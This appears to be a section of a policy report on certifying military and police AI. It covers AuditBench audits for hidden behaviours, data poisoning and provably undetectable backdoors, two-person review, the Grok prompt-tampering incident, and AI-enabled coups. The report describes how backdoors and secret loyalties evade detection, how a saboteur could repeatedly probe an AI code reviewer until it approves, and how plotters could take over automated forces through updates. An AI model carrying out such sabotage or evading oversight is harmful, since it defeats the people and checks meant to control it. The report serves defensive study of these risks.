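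The audit suggests that access matters a great deal, but it involved only one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior, succeeding if any guess was right. Each model was investigated 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

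| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that wrote varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus an attempt to make the model more honest by altering its internal activity | 22.3% |

Results varied widely around these averages. With ordinary conversation, the investigator identified one behavior in 60 of 64 attempts and another in only 17. The best tool found more than 80 percent of the behaviors that models had learned from documents describing them. It helped much less when models had learned from examples of the behavior, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A saboteur would presumably choose the kind of training that is hardest to detect.

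Tools that examined the inside of the model generally did worse than the best methods of questioning it. This is consistent with the earlier audit, because its successful teams could also search the training data. The hidden objective there came partly from documents about graders' mistakes, which those teams could find by searching.

*AuditBench* probably underestimates what investigators can do today, because its investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model from 2025. But the test was also lenient, because it gave the investigator ten guesses and the information that every model had a planted behavior. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the investigator would have wrongly flagged a model without one, which a certifier also needs to know.

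More specialized scanners do better on simple backdoors. Malware scanners can catch harmful code packaged with a model, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), but a behavior trained into the weights is harder to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner for such behavior detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. The scanner was less consistent when the hidden behavior was writing insecure code, which can take many forms.

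Some methods give a clue about what triggers a hidden behavior without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that behaved normally unless a prompt began with a tag about deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them triggered the behavior. An investigator could use this lead to choose further tests, but a certifier with a deadline might not know whether to reject the model.

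Investigators can learn much more about a hidden behavior once they know its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly from activity inside the models, and could suppress the switch by altering some of that activity. This would help after someone had discovered an attack, but it doesn't solve the verifier's main problem, which is finding hidden behavior when the trigger is unknown.

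A detector could also check the model while it runs. In controlled experiments, simple detectors that read the model's internal activity could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even though they were built without using the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that they scored above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A fielded system could use such a detector as an extra alarm, alongside a verified monitor that limits what the model can do. The developer would have to retest the detector after every update, because retraining can change the activity the detector relies on.

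### How little bad data it takes

A saboteur may not need access to the weights, because a backdoor can enter through the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, using more data for larger models, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size they tested, whereas researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data.

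This makes spot checks of the data almost useless. If an average document had 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset would contain 260 million documents, and about one in a million would be malicious. A verifier who read 10,000 of them at random would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing a bad one. Software can search the whole dataset, but the verifier has to know roughly what to look for. The backdoors in the main experiments were simple, so the same number of malicious documents might not be enough for a more complicated behavior.

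A drone's vision model uses far fewer training examples, so a team could inspect every picture and label. This would catch many crude attacks but would not eliminate the risk. Reese and colleagues describe attacks in which no individual training picture looks suspicious, and others that use ordinary objects as triggers without altering the pictures.

Developers also often start from a model that someone else trained, and a backdoor in that model can survive when they adapt it to a new task. If a drone company adapted a public image model, checking only the company's own pictures would miss most of the training data that shaped the weights.

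### Backdoors that no test can find

Mathematical results suggest that better detectors will never fully solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves two main results under standard cryptographic assumptions. A dishonest developer can give any model a backdoor that no efficient test can find by sending the model inputs and studying its outputs. For certain simple kinds of model, the backdoor also stays hidden from someone who has the weights and training data.

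Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for some deeper networks. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer compresses the input from *n* numbers to a smaller number, *m*, using a table of random numbers that training never changes.
- The later layers can't turn a small difference into a very large one, or a large difference into a very small one.
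- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

Whoever trains such a model can keep a secret pattern that, when added to any input, hardly changes the output. They could use it to make the model treat two very different images as nearly the same. Backdoored models are so similar to honestly trained ones that even a test with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing. For a model that compresses *n* numbers to *m*, the test's advantage over guessing is at most roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, so compressing a million numbers to 100 would limit it to around 1 percent.

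Outsiders can't find comparable pairs of inputs in a reasonable time if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe. The developer's advantage over outsiders grows roughly as 2 to the power of *n*/*m*. A fast way to solve the lattice problems would remove this advantage, but it wouldn't make the backdoored model any easier to distinguish from an honest one.

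Most models in use don't meet these conditions. Developers normally train the first layer of a vision model along with the rest, and large language models generally don't satisfy the second condition. Bogdanov and colleagues note that a 2024 result does cover some language models, but it depends on a form of cryptography far too slow for practical use. The theory therefore rules out a detector that works on every possible model, but it may still be possible to check a particular drone's model.

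The 2026 result also shows a weakness in repeating the training. The dishonest developer uses the normal data and training method and changes only how the random numbers for the first layer are chosen. If the verifier repeated the training with the same random numbers, the weights would match exactly and both copies would contain the backdoor. To prevent this, the verifier could choose the seed for the random numbers after the developer had handed over the data and code. If nobody trusted the verifier with this choice either, each side could commit to a secret number in advance, and the two could then combine their numbers to make the seed.

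### What a cross-check team could certify today

The nuclear cross-check has to establish that software does only what it is authorized to do. No team can establish this for a trained model of any useful size, but a team could support several narrower claims.

| Claim | Vision model on a drone | Large language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fielded weights are the approved ones | Yes | Yes |
| The runtime contains no hidden instructions | Yes, if the developer wrote it for review | Unlikely with current software |
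| The weights came from the declared data and code | Yes, if the developer made training repeatable | Possible in principle, but very expensive |
| A search found no backdoor of a known type | Yes, with a measured rate of misses | Only for simple types, and mostly in smaller models |
| The model has no hidden behavior | No | No |

The drone's model is small enough that a verifier could retrain it completely, perhaps several times. A vision model of this kind might have tens of millions of weights, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. The verifier could also train its own version on data it had inspected and compare the two on secret test images. If the developer's version treated one type of vehicle very differently, the verifier could ask the developer why.

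A claim about known types of backdoor would be worth little without an estimate of how many the search misses. To get one, a second team could plant harmless backdoors in some copies of the drone's model, leave other copies clean, and give them all to the verifier unlabeled. If the verifier found 45 of 50 planted backdoors, the certificate could report that result and the number of false alarms. The result would apply only to backdoors like those the second team planted.

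Today, a certificate for a large language model could honestly cover little more than the file's identity and the tests people had run on it. That might be enough for a model that summarizes reports for an officer who also reads the originals, but it would be a poor basis for letting a model choose targets.

For either kind of model, the verifier would need much more than the ability to send it questions:

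- the exact weights, with permission to run, alter and retrain them
- all the training data, including its labels and where each part came from
- the training code, the random seed, and the hashes and intermediate copies saved during training
- the same material for any earlier model that the developer started from

Few commercial developers release all of this, and a military buyer would have to require it in the contract before training began, because nobody can recover records that the developer never kept. Later updates would take less work to trace, because the verifier could start from the last certified weights and replay only the new training. The verifier would still have to search the whole model for backdoors again.

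## Whether a second person catches errors and abuse

No search can prove that a trained model is free of hidden behavior, so someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to release the model. Requiring two people to agree is a fairly easy precaution, and both the nuclear rules and ordinary software companies rely on it. Its value depends on how often the second person notices something the first one missed.

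### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose an engineer reviewing updates misses 10 percent of faults. If a second engineer is equally good and makes mistakes independently, both will miss 1 percent of faults (0.1 × 0.1). If the second engineer always approves what the first approved, the pair will still miss 10 percent.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each person misses a share *m* of the faults, and the second simply follows the first in a share *c* of cases, the pair misses *m* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*]. With *m* at 10 percent, the results are:

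| How often the second engineer follows the first | Faults that both miss |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 1% |
| 10% of the time | 1.9% |
| 50% of the time | 5.5% |
| 90% of the time | 9.1% |
| Always | 10% |

If the second engineer follows the first just one time in ten, the number of faults that get through nearly doubles. If the second engineer does so half the time, the pair misses slightly more faults than a single engineer who misses 5 percent, so a company might gain more by giving one reviewer better tools. This can happen even when the second engineer is diligent, because two people who rely on the same misleading test report can make the same mistake without speaking to each other.

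Sabotage is different because a saboteur can choose when to act. Suppose one in 1,000 people with release authority would abuse it. If people turn corrupt independently, the chance that two picked at random are both corrupt is one in a million. But a corrupt engineer needs only a partner who approves updates without reading them, and can wait until such a colleague is on duty.

### Six warheads at Minot

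On August 30, 2007, a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana carrying six nuclear warheads that the crew didn't know about. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles after removing their warheads. Each pylon, a rack that hangs under the wing, held six missiles, and two pylons were due to fly that day. Staff at Minot had replaced one of the two with a different pylon, but some schedules still listed the original. The handling team therefore collected the original pylon, whose missiles still had their warheads.

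The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) says that four groups at Minot should have verified what was inside the missiles. The *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* by Maj. Gen. Douglas Raaberg, the Air Force's investigator, gives more detail on what they did instead.

| Who had to check | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| The crew that opened the storage shelter | They did not shine a flashlight into each missile's small window to read the payload label |
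| The tow crew | The driver hooked up the pylon without verifying the payload |
| The aircraft's crew chief | The chief accepted the load without the required verification |
| The aircrew | The radar navigator looked at one missile, on the pylon that really was unarmed |

If each of the four checks had failed independently 10 percent of the time, all four would have failed together about once in 10,000 moves. They failed together because everyone believed the missiles were unarmed. A control center also authorized the move without looking at its tracking software, which listed the warheads.

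One person, the head of a maintenance bay, did object. When a colleague phoned her and mentioned the pylon, she told him that her shop had never prepared it. He called the team at the shelter, and its leader told him he was looking at the wrong schedule. He then checked another schedule and a whiteboard, found the pylon on both, and let the move continue. But the whiteboard was based on notes from a meeting that had used the faulty planning slides, so at least one of his two sources repeated the original error.

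The two-person rule applied at the shelter, where the first two people inside were supposed to enter together and check the missiles before anyone did anything else. Raaberg blamed the team for skipping the checks, not for leaving someone alone with a weapon. The squadron had assigned only the minimum crew to the aircraft, so it could not have two weapons-qualified navigators inspect the load.

These shortcuts had become routine. According to the Defense Science Board, the initial check should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews had started connecting the tow vehicle before the check was finished. Some crews thought "verify" didn't require a physical look. Inspectors had missed the problem, although a two-person handling crew had failed a surprise test on these same checks two months earlier. One member of that crew was on the team that moved the warheads.

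The missile force still had people verify a warhead's serial number and sign for it each time it changed hands. The bomber force had dropped this procedure, which was better because it made the recipient look at the warhead itself instead of relying on what the last person believed. The board recommended restoring the procedure for cruise missiles.

A ground crew at Barksdale found the warheads by following the proper procedure. By then, 36 hours had passed, according to PBS's *Air Force Officers Fired Over Mistaken Flying of Nuclear Warheads* (2007). The B-52's crew couldn't have armed or launched the missiles, though they could have jettisoned them in an emergency. The ground crew presumably expected unarmed missiles, as the earlier crews had, but properly doing a fifth check was enough to catch the error that four checks done in name only had missed.

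### Cheating at Malmstrom

A second person also has to be willing to report a colleague. In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests, which had a pass mark of 90 percent (Raatz, 2014). PBS reported that the cheating lasted from November 2011 to November 2013.

Investigators found misconduct by 79 officers. Of these, 28 both sent and received answers, and five knew about the cheating but did not report it, according to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*. The official report said the scheme might not have come to light without a separate drug investigation, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

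At Malmstrom, dozens of officers kept their cheating on tests secret for two years. Two-person control didn't cover the tests, but the same officers worked in pairs at the launch controls. Their silence counts against an assumption behind the nuclear rules, that somebody is more likely to report a plot if it needs more people.

The officers might still have reported someone for tampering with a missile. Sharing answers probably seemed harmless, especially as their leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" misconduct, according to investigators quoted in the Observer-Reporter. The officers may not have needed the answers. When the Air Force ordered the whole missile force to retake the test, 97 of the first 100 people passed, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. Skipped reviews at an AI company would look more like this cheating than like a plot. An engineer who approves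 a friend's update without reading it, and expects the same favor next week, may not feel that either of them has done anything serious.

We can't tell from the Minot and Malmstrom cases how often two-person control fails. A failure can lead to investigations and dismissals, but the public is unlikely to hear about it when a technician stops a partner from opening the wrong panel, or when the partner never tries because someone is watching.

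### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals offer better data because nurses check drug doses thousands of times a day and researchers can watch them. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a dose before a patient receives it. In an independent double-check, each nurse works through the steps without hearing the other's answer. In a "primed" check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by naming the drug.

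*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give about 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. Policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70 percent of the doses. A second nurse took part in almost all of these checks, but the nurses shared information for 93 percent of those doses and checked independently for only 1 percent.

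The required double-checks made no measurable difference. Observers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one, using a broad definition of error that included departures from hospital procedure. When a double-check wasn't required, there were 29 errors per 100 doses if nurses chose to do one and 37 if they didn't. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, or when they had time to do the check properly.

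To test whether true independence would help, Westbrook and colleagues had 82 nurses look for planted errors in a simulation. They published the results in March 2026.

| | One nurse | Two nurses checking independently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All nurses | 66% of errors caught | 78% |
| Five or more years of experience | 63% | 83% |
| Less than five years | 73% | 67% |

The drop among newer nurses was small enough to be chance. Overall, a single nurse missed 34 percent of the errors, so two independent nurses should have missed about 11 percent, but they missed 22 percent. By the formula above, it was as if the second nurse had followed the first about half the time, even though the experiment required them to work independently.

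One likely cause is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when someone else shares the task. Westbrook reports that individual nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect planted errors when they worked in pairs, though a pair together still caught more than one nurse alone.

Westbrook leads a campaign to stop hospitals requiring double-checks. One hospital spends about 300 nursing hours a day on them. The article also cites a study of an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk drugs. The study found no rise in errors or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 patients. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found too little evidence that two checkers were better than one.

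Double checks often fail because of working conditions. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms or the lack of a second nurse. They also skipped checks they thought unnecessary. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

These findings are a good reason not to require two signatures on every trivial software change. They apply less to releasing a new model to a fleet of drones, which might happen every two weeks instead of 3,000 times a day and so leaves time for a careful independent check. The studies also involved nurses making honest mistakes. A colleague's presence might deter someone who wanted to poison a patient, even if that colleague was bad at spotting a misplaced decimal point.

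### Can more checkers make things worse?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear plants. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the plants less secure, for three reasons:

- A problem in one guard can defeat the others. In particular, each new guard might be the insider who helps the attackers.
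- Guards may shirk because they expect others to do the work.
- Managers may overcompensate by taking bigger risks because they feel protected.

The danger from insiders grows quickly as guards are added. If one guard in 1,000 would help an attacker, a force of 100 has nearly a 10 percent chance of including at least one. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the mechanisms are plausible, but not how strong they are at a real plant.

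Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepted much of this and added other ways a larger force could backfire. For example, guards might stop feeling like valued members of a team. Interviews suggested that some of this was already happening at American plants. But Bunn replied that such arguments prove only that managers should think carefully about the number of guards, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

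For software updates, Sagan's point about insiders depends on what the extra person can do. A guard carries a gun and can open doors, whereas a second approver who can only refuse updates can delay one but can't send a malicious one. Adding a second person who can release updates alone roughly doubles the number of possible traitors, but if both people must approve, a traitor has to corrupt or deceive the other. A company that names a deputy to approve updates when the manager is away should check whether either of them can now release an update alone.

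Shirking is harder to prevent by design. Requiring a third or fourth signature could make everyone less careful, since each person can assume the others have read the update.

### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Its maker, xAI, said that early on May 14 someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. The change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

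xAI already had a review process for changes to the prompt, but the person responsible had bypassed it. The company didn't name the person or explain how they had done it. It promised to publish Grok's prompts so that outsiders could examine every change, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch the bot's answers around the clock.

The review failed because someone could install the change without it, and a second person can't catch problems in an update they never see. xAI already had a warning in February, when one of its co-founders said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone.

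Users noticed the May change within hours because Grok posts in public. The public doesn't see the output of a drone fleet or a patrol-car camera, so a skipped review there could go unnoticed for much longer.

Making review impossible to bypass would have addressed the May incident, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers catch problems. In July 2025, Grok posted praise of Hitler, and xAI blamed a code update that had been live for about 16 hours. xAI did not describe that update as unauthorized.

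### When AI writes the update

Two-person review assumes that one person writes a change and another reads it. But AI now writes much of the code, and human reviewers can't keep up.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21, and the company labeled about 90 percent of all changes as written by AI. The total number of changes had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

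| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

A human reviewer approved about half of all changes without writing anything, both before and after. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully. By the end, nearly a third of the changes had no human reviewer, and the company had started to approve some changes automatically.

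Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence against sabotage, because developers reverse only the changes whose faults they notice. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss security incidents and long-term maintenance problems. The company was unusually keen on AI, so other firms may have changed less.

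AI developers show a similar pattern in their open-source work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use, but less than 30 percent of changes by "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many AI agents at once. Part of that gap predates the agents, since people reviewed only about half of this group's changes in early 2024.

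Suppose a developer asks an AI to improve a drone's targeting software and submits the result without reading it. If a second AI approves the change, the records will list an author and a reviewer even though no person has read the code.

An AI reviewer does have advantages over a tired colleague. It can read every line of every change, and it doesn't owe anyone a favor. But several things can make it less independent than it looks:

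- If the same model writes and reviews the code, it is likely to have the same blind spots both times. If someone has planted a backdoor in the model, it could write the sabotage and then approve it.
- A model from another company is a better choice, but the two may have learned from much of the same public code.
- A saboteur with access to the reviewing model can privately try one version after another until it approves one. Nobody can rehearse against a human reviewer a thousand times without attracting attention.
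- Whoever can edit the reviewer's instructions can tell it what to ignore, much as someone rewrote Grok's.

A company can measure the first two problems. It could plant 1,000 harmless faults in test updates and see which ones each reviewer misses. If two AI reviewers each miss 100 faults and only about ten are the same, their mistakes are independent. If 70 are the same, the second reviewer adds little. The test would work equally well on a person and an AI, or on two people.

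An AI reviewer that did well could reasonably count as an independent check for mistakes. It shouldn't replace the second person who authorizes a release, because its approval is only as trustworthy as whoever controls its settings. The Department of War already requires human approval of AI-written changes to critical functions, but at the rate of work He and colleagues found, it will be difficult to give the approver enough time to read the changes.

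### When a second approval adds protection

For an update to armed or police AI, a second approval is likely to catch mistakes if the second person:

1. examines the exact file that will go into the field, and reaches a conclusion before seeing the first person's;
2. uses different evidence, such as test images that the developer didn't supply;
3. can understand the evidence, and has few enough updates to review each one properly;
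4. can refuse without suffering for it.

To stop abuse, the equipment itself must also reject any update that doesn't have both approvals, including urgent updates and small changes to instructions or settings. Neither approver should be able to choose the other, act in the other's place or alter the other's tools. It also helps if they work for separate organizations, as the nuclear verifier and developer do, since colleagues on the same team are more likely to trade favors.

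Someone outside the pair should also test whether the second approver catches bad updates, by occasionally submitting one with a planted fault to a copy of the release system that isn't connected to the fleet. If the approver passes 20 out of 20 bad updates, they probably catch less than about 14 percent of them in general. The organization should then fix the review or stop counting it as a safeguard.

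## Whether the controls restrain those in command

Two approvers in separate organizations may still take orders from the same person, who could order both to approve a harmful update. Nuclear surety has this limit by design. Its controls stop subordinates from using a weapon without authority, but they don't stop misuse by the people who hold that authority.

### Orders from competent authority

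The second surety standard guards against anyone deliberately arming or launching a nuclear weapon, except under emergency war orders or "when directed by competent authority". In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this policy to 1948, when the National Security Council left the decision to the president.

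The U.S. president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a crisis, senior officers would explain the options. The president would choose one, confirm his or her identity with a set of codes, and send the order to the Pentagon and U.S. Strategic Command. Gen. Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman would help authenticate the order and ensure that the president was "fully informed". Officers may question whether an order is legal, but this is more likely to lead to discussion and changes than to a refusal. They have no formal power to reject an order because they think it is unwise.

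Dumbacher, of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the president's sole authority was partly a control on subordinates, since it helped ensure that a rogue commander couldn't start a nuclear war. Today's reform proposals instead address the danger of a president ordering an unwise first strike.

The president decides alone partly because there may be little time. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine in half that time, so some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Even people who want to limit the president's authority accept that there would be no time to consult Congress during a nuclear attack. Recent bills therefore focus on first use. One would require the defense secretary to inform Congress before acting on a nuclear order if Congress had not declared war.

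Software updates don't have this problem. Even an urgent new model takes hours or days to train and test, so a second institution would have time to examine it. A country could leave the president's launch authority alone and still require outside consent before anyone changes the AI on its armed drones.

The exception for competent authority also covers only the use of a weapon. Nothing in the second standard lets a president or general skip the certification of new software. But certification rests largely on rules that the Pentagon and the Air Force wrote and can change.

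### Where independence ends inside the government

Suppose the general who leads a major command wants a new version of the bomber's software in service quickly, even though the verifier has found a fault in it. If the developer and the verifier are both government organizations, this general may oversee both. A general who controls their budgets and promotions could pressure both.

The Safety Center is outside the command and can refuse to certify the design. It has less power over operating rules, because the general may approve a deviation that the center has not endorsed. The U.S. Air Force requires the command to send the center a copy of the paperwork, and the center may then deny or remove the certification. It is not required to do so, and could be persuaded not to. When the Air Force issued this instruction in 2020, its chief of safety was a major general, two ranks below the four-star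 general who leads Air Force Global Strike Command.

The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy add protection against the Air Force's leaders. A general who controlled the developer, the verifier and the Safety Center would not control the National Security Agency's codes or the software inside the warhead. If equipment from the Department of Energy does not meet the required safety probabilities, the two departments must find compensating measures together. The under secretary for acquisition then helps identify who can accept the remaining risk.

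| Separate body | Whom it can resist | Who can give orders to both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A government verifier | A government developer | The head of the major command |
| The Safety Center | The head of the major command | The Air Force chief of staff |
| The National Security Agency, for its own codes and equipment | Air Force leaders | The secretary of war |
| The Department of Energy, for its own equipment | The secretary of war | The president |

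Each separation in the table protects against a more senior official than the one above it, but no separation within the executive branch protects against the president. Most armed AI lacks even the separations in the last two rows. A military service can buy a drone, order its tests and control its updates without needing anything from another department.

### Soldiers who can refuse

A president could hardly use nuclear missiles to take control of the capital, but armed drones and police AI would be much better suited to seizing power at home. Misuse by those in command is therefore a more serious problem for these systems than one would infer from the nuclear rules. Until now, the main protection against it has been that leaders need soldiers and police officers to carry out their orders.

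President Yoon Suk Yeol tested this protection in December 2024, when he declared martial law in South Korea and sent troops to the National Assembly. Prosecutors say Yoon ordered them to break in and open fire if necessary, according to Lawfare. Legislators and other citizens stood in their way, and one legislator grabbed the barrel of a soldier's rifle. The soldiers didn't open fire, and within hours the assembly voted to end martial law.

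American troops must also disobey clearly unlawful orders. Ghiotto (2025) argues that the military should be the final check on a president who orders a coup, because the Supreme Court's ruling on presidential immunity might protect the president from prosecution but doesn't make the order lawful.

However, soldiers are an unreliable check. Courts presume that orders are lawful and have rejected disobedience as a way to challenge that presumption unless the order is clearly unlawful (Opinio Juris, *Reforming Military Obedience*, 2026). Maurer (2026) warned in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* that without clear definitions, troops risk obeying unlawful orders. In a June 2025 poll of roughly 800 American troops, only 9 percent said they would obey any order, but 69 percent of those asked about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city said they would obey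 it (Kiowa County Press, *Just follow orders or obey the law?*).

An article in Lawfare argues that relying on unelected officers to correct civilian leaders could turn the military into a political arbiter. This is a good reason not to make generals the judges of ordinary policy. The argument is less persuasive when a leader orders troops to shoot legislators, because that leader is already attacking the institutions that are supposed to control the military.

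Soldiers' ability to refuse is an unreliable check, but it can still matter when an order needs thousands of them, because a leader can't be sure in advance who will refuse, and a few refusals may encourage others. If a fleet of drones replaces those soldiers, the outcome depends on what the drones' model will do, and whoever controls the updates can change that overnight. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, and asks whether military AI can leave room for the same kind of disobedience.

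### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought developed this concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

1. Military or government leaders replace people with AI that is openly loyal to them, so they no longer need human supporters.
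2. The head of an AI project builds in a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army has deployed them.
3. A few officials keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons until they are strong enough to take over.

Nuclear-style controls would help most against a loyalty that a developer secretly builds into a model. A cross-check team would at least look for such sabotage, although no one can yet reliably detect a hidden loyalty in a large model. A loyalty that leaders openly order is harder to stop this way. If a defense secretary orders a model that obeys the secretary above all others, a verifier might correctly report that the model meets its requirements.

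Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share access to their best systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for government use of AI, oversee the companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would keep one company's backdoor from reaching every drone, but it would do little to restrain a commander who could update the drones from every supplier.

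The argument depends on AI that can do most of what soldiers and officials do. Today's drones still need people to arm, launch and repair them, so the more immediate danger is a plot that needs fewer people, rather than none. A plotter would also have to trust the AI, because once it had replaced the soldiers, there might be nobody left to restrain it. That risk could deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and lose control to the AI.

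Leaders could also abuse the proposed safeguards. A leader who claimed to be preventing a coup could install allies to supervise the AI companies, or seize power first for fear that a rival would. Oversight protects against a coup only if the overseers don't all owe their jobs to the same person.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which cites Davidson and colleagues, adds that plotters could take over an existing automated army through political subversion, backdoors, cyberattacks or instructions insiders have inserted. Most of these methods could involve an update.

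### Whether a model or its maker can refuse

One response is to train AI to refuse as a soldier might. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its general-access models, notes that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate. It asks the AI model Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. It also lists helping with an extreme and illegitimate seizure of power among the few things Claude should never do, whatever the instructions.

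A model that refuses plainly illegal orders could be useful to a country whose leaders gave them. But the refusal lasts only until someone with update authority retrains the model. A soldier can remember the oath after a change of commander, but an update can completely replace the weights that made the model refuse. Any update that changes when a model refuses therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as one that changes what it can recognize.

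Treating a model as a conscientious soldier is also open to objections. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that society normally reserves this treatment for people with genuine moral commitments. According to another critique, in Lawfare, a political constitution protects the people by limiting the ruler's power, which Anthropic's document is not designed to do.

The company that makes a model can also refuse to allow some uses of it. In 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

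The courts' responses were mixed. In April, an appeals court refused to pause Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, while a California judge was blocking a wider government ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In May, two of the appeals court's three judges questioned whether they could second-guess the defense secretary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing its views on AI, according to Fortune (2026).

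Even a victory in court may not settle such a dispute. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael saying the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The Pentagon had also designated the company under a different law, and Anthropic was challenging that designation separately.

A vendor can withhold only its own model, and the government can buy from someone else. According to War on the Rocks, a government memorandum has since required the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that limit how it uses their technology. Many people would also object to letting a private company decide what an elected government's weapons can do. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that the state should control versions, constraints and audit records, and treat each company's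 model as a replaceable part. This would protect the government from its suppliers, but if one department held all that control, even fewer people could refuse its leaders.

### Dividing update authority between institutions

A more durable arrangement would give a public institution outside the chain of command its own signing key. The drones or patrol cars would reject any update that didn't carry both signatures.

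| Who must agree | What it could block | How leaders could capture it | What could happen in an emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A second agency | An update that fails the agency's own tests | The president replaces its head | An engineer on duty tests and signs the update within hours |
| A legislature's inspector | Little directly, though the legislature could cut off money | The ruling party appoints a loyalist, or the military denies access | The inspector examines the update after release |
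| A court | A new use that breaks the law | Judges defer to officials or hear only one side | Officials install the update and seek approval within days |
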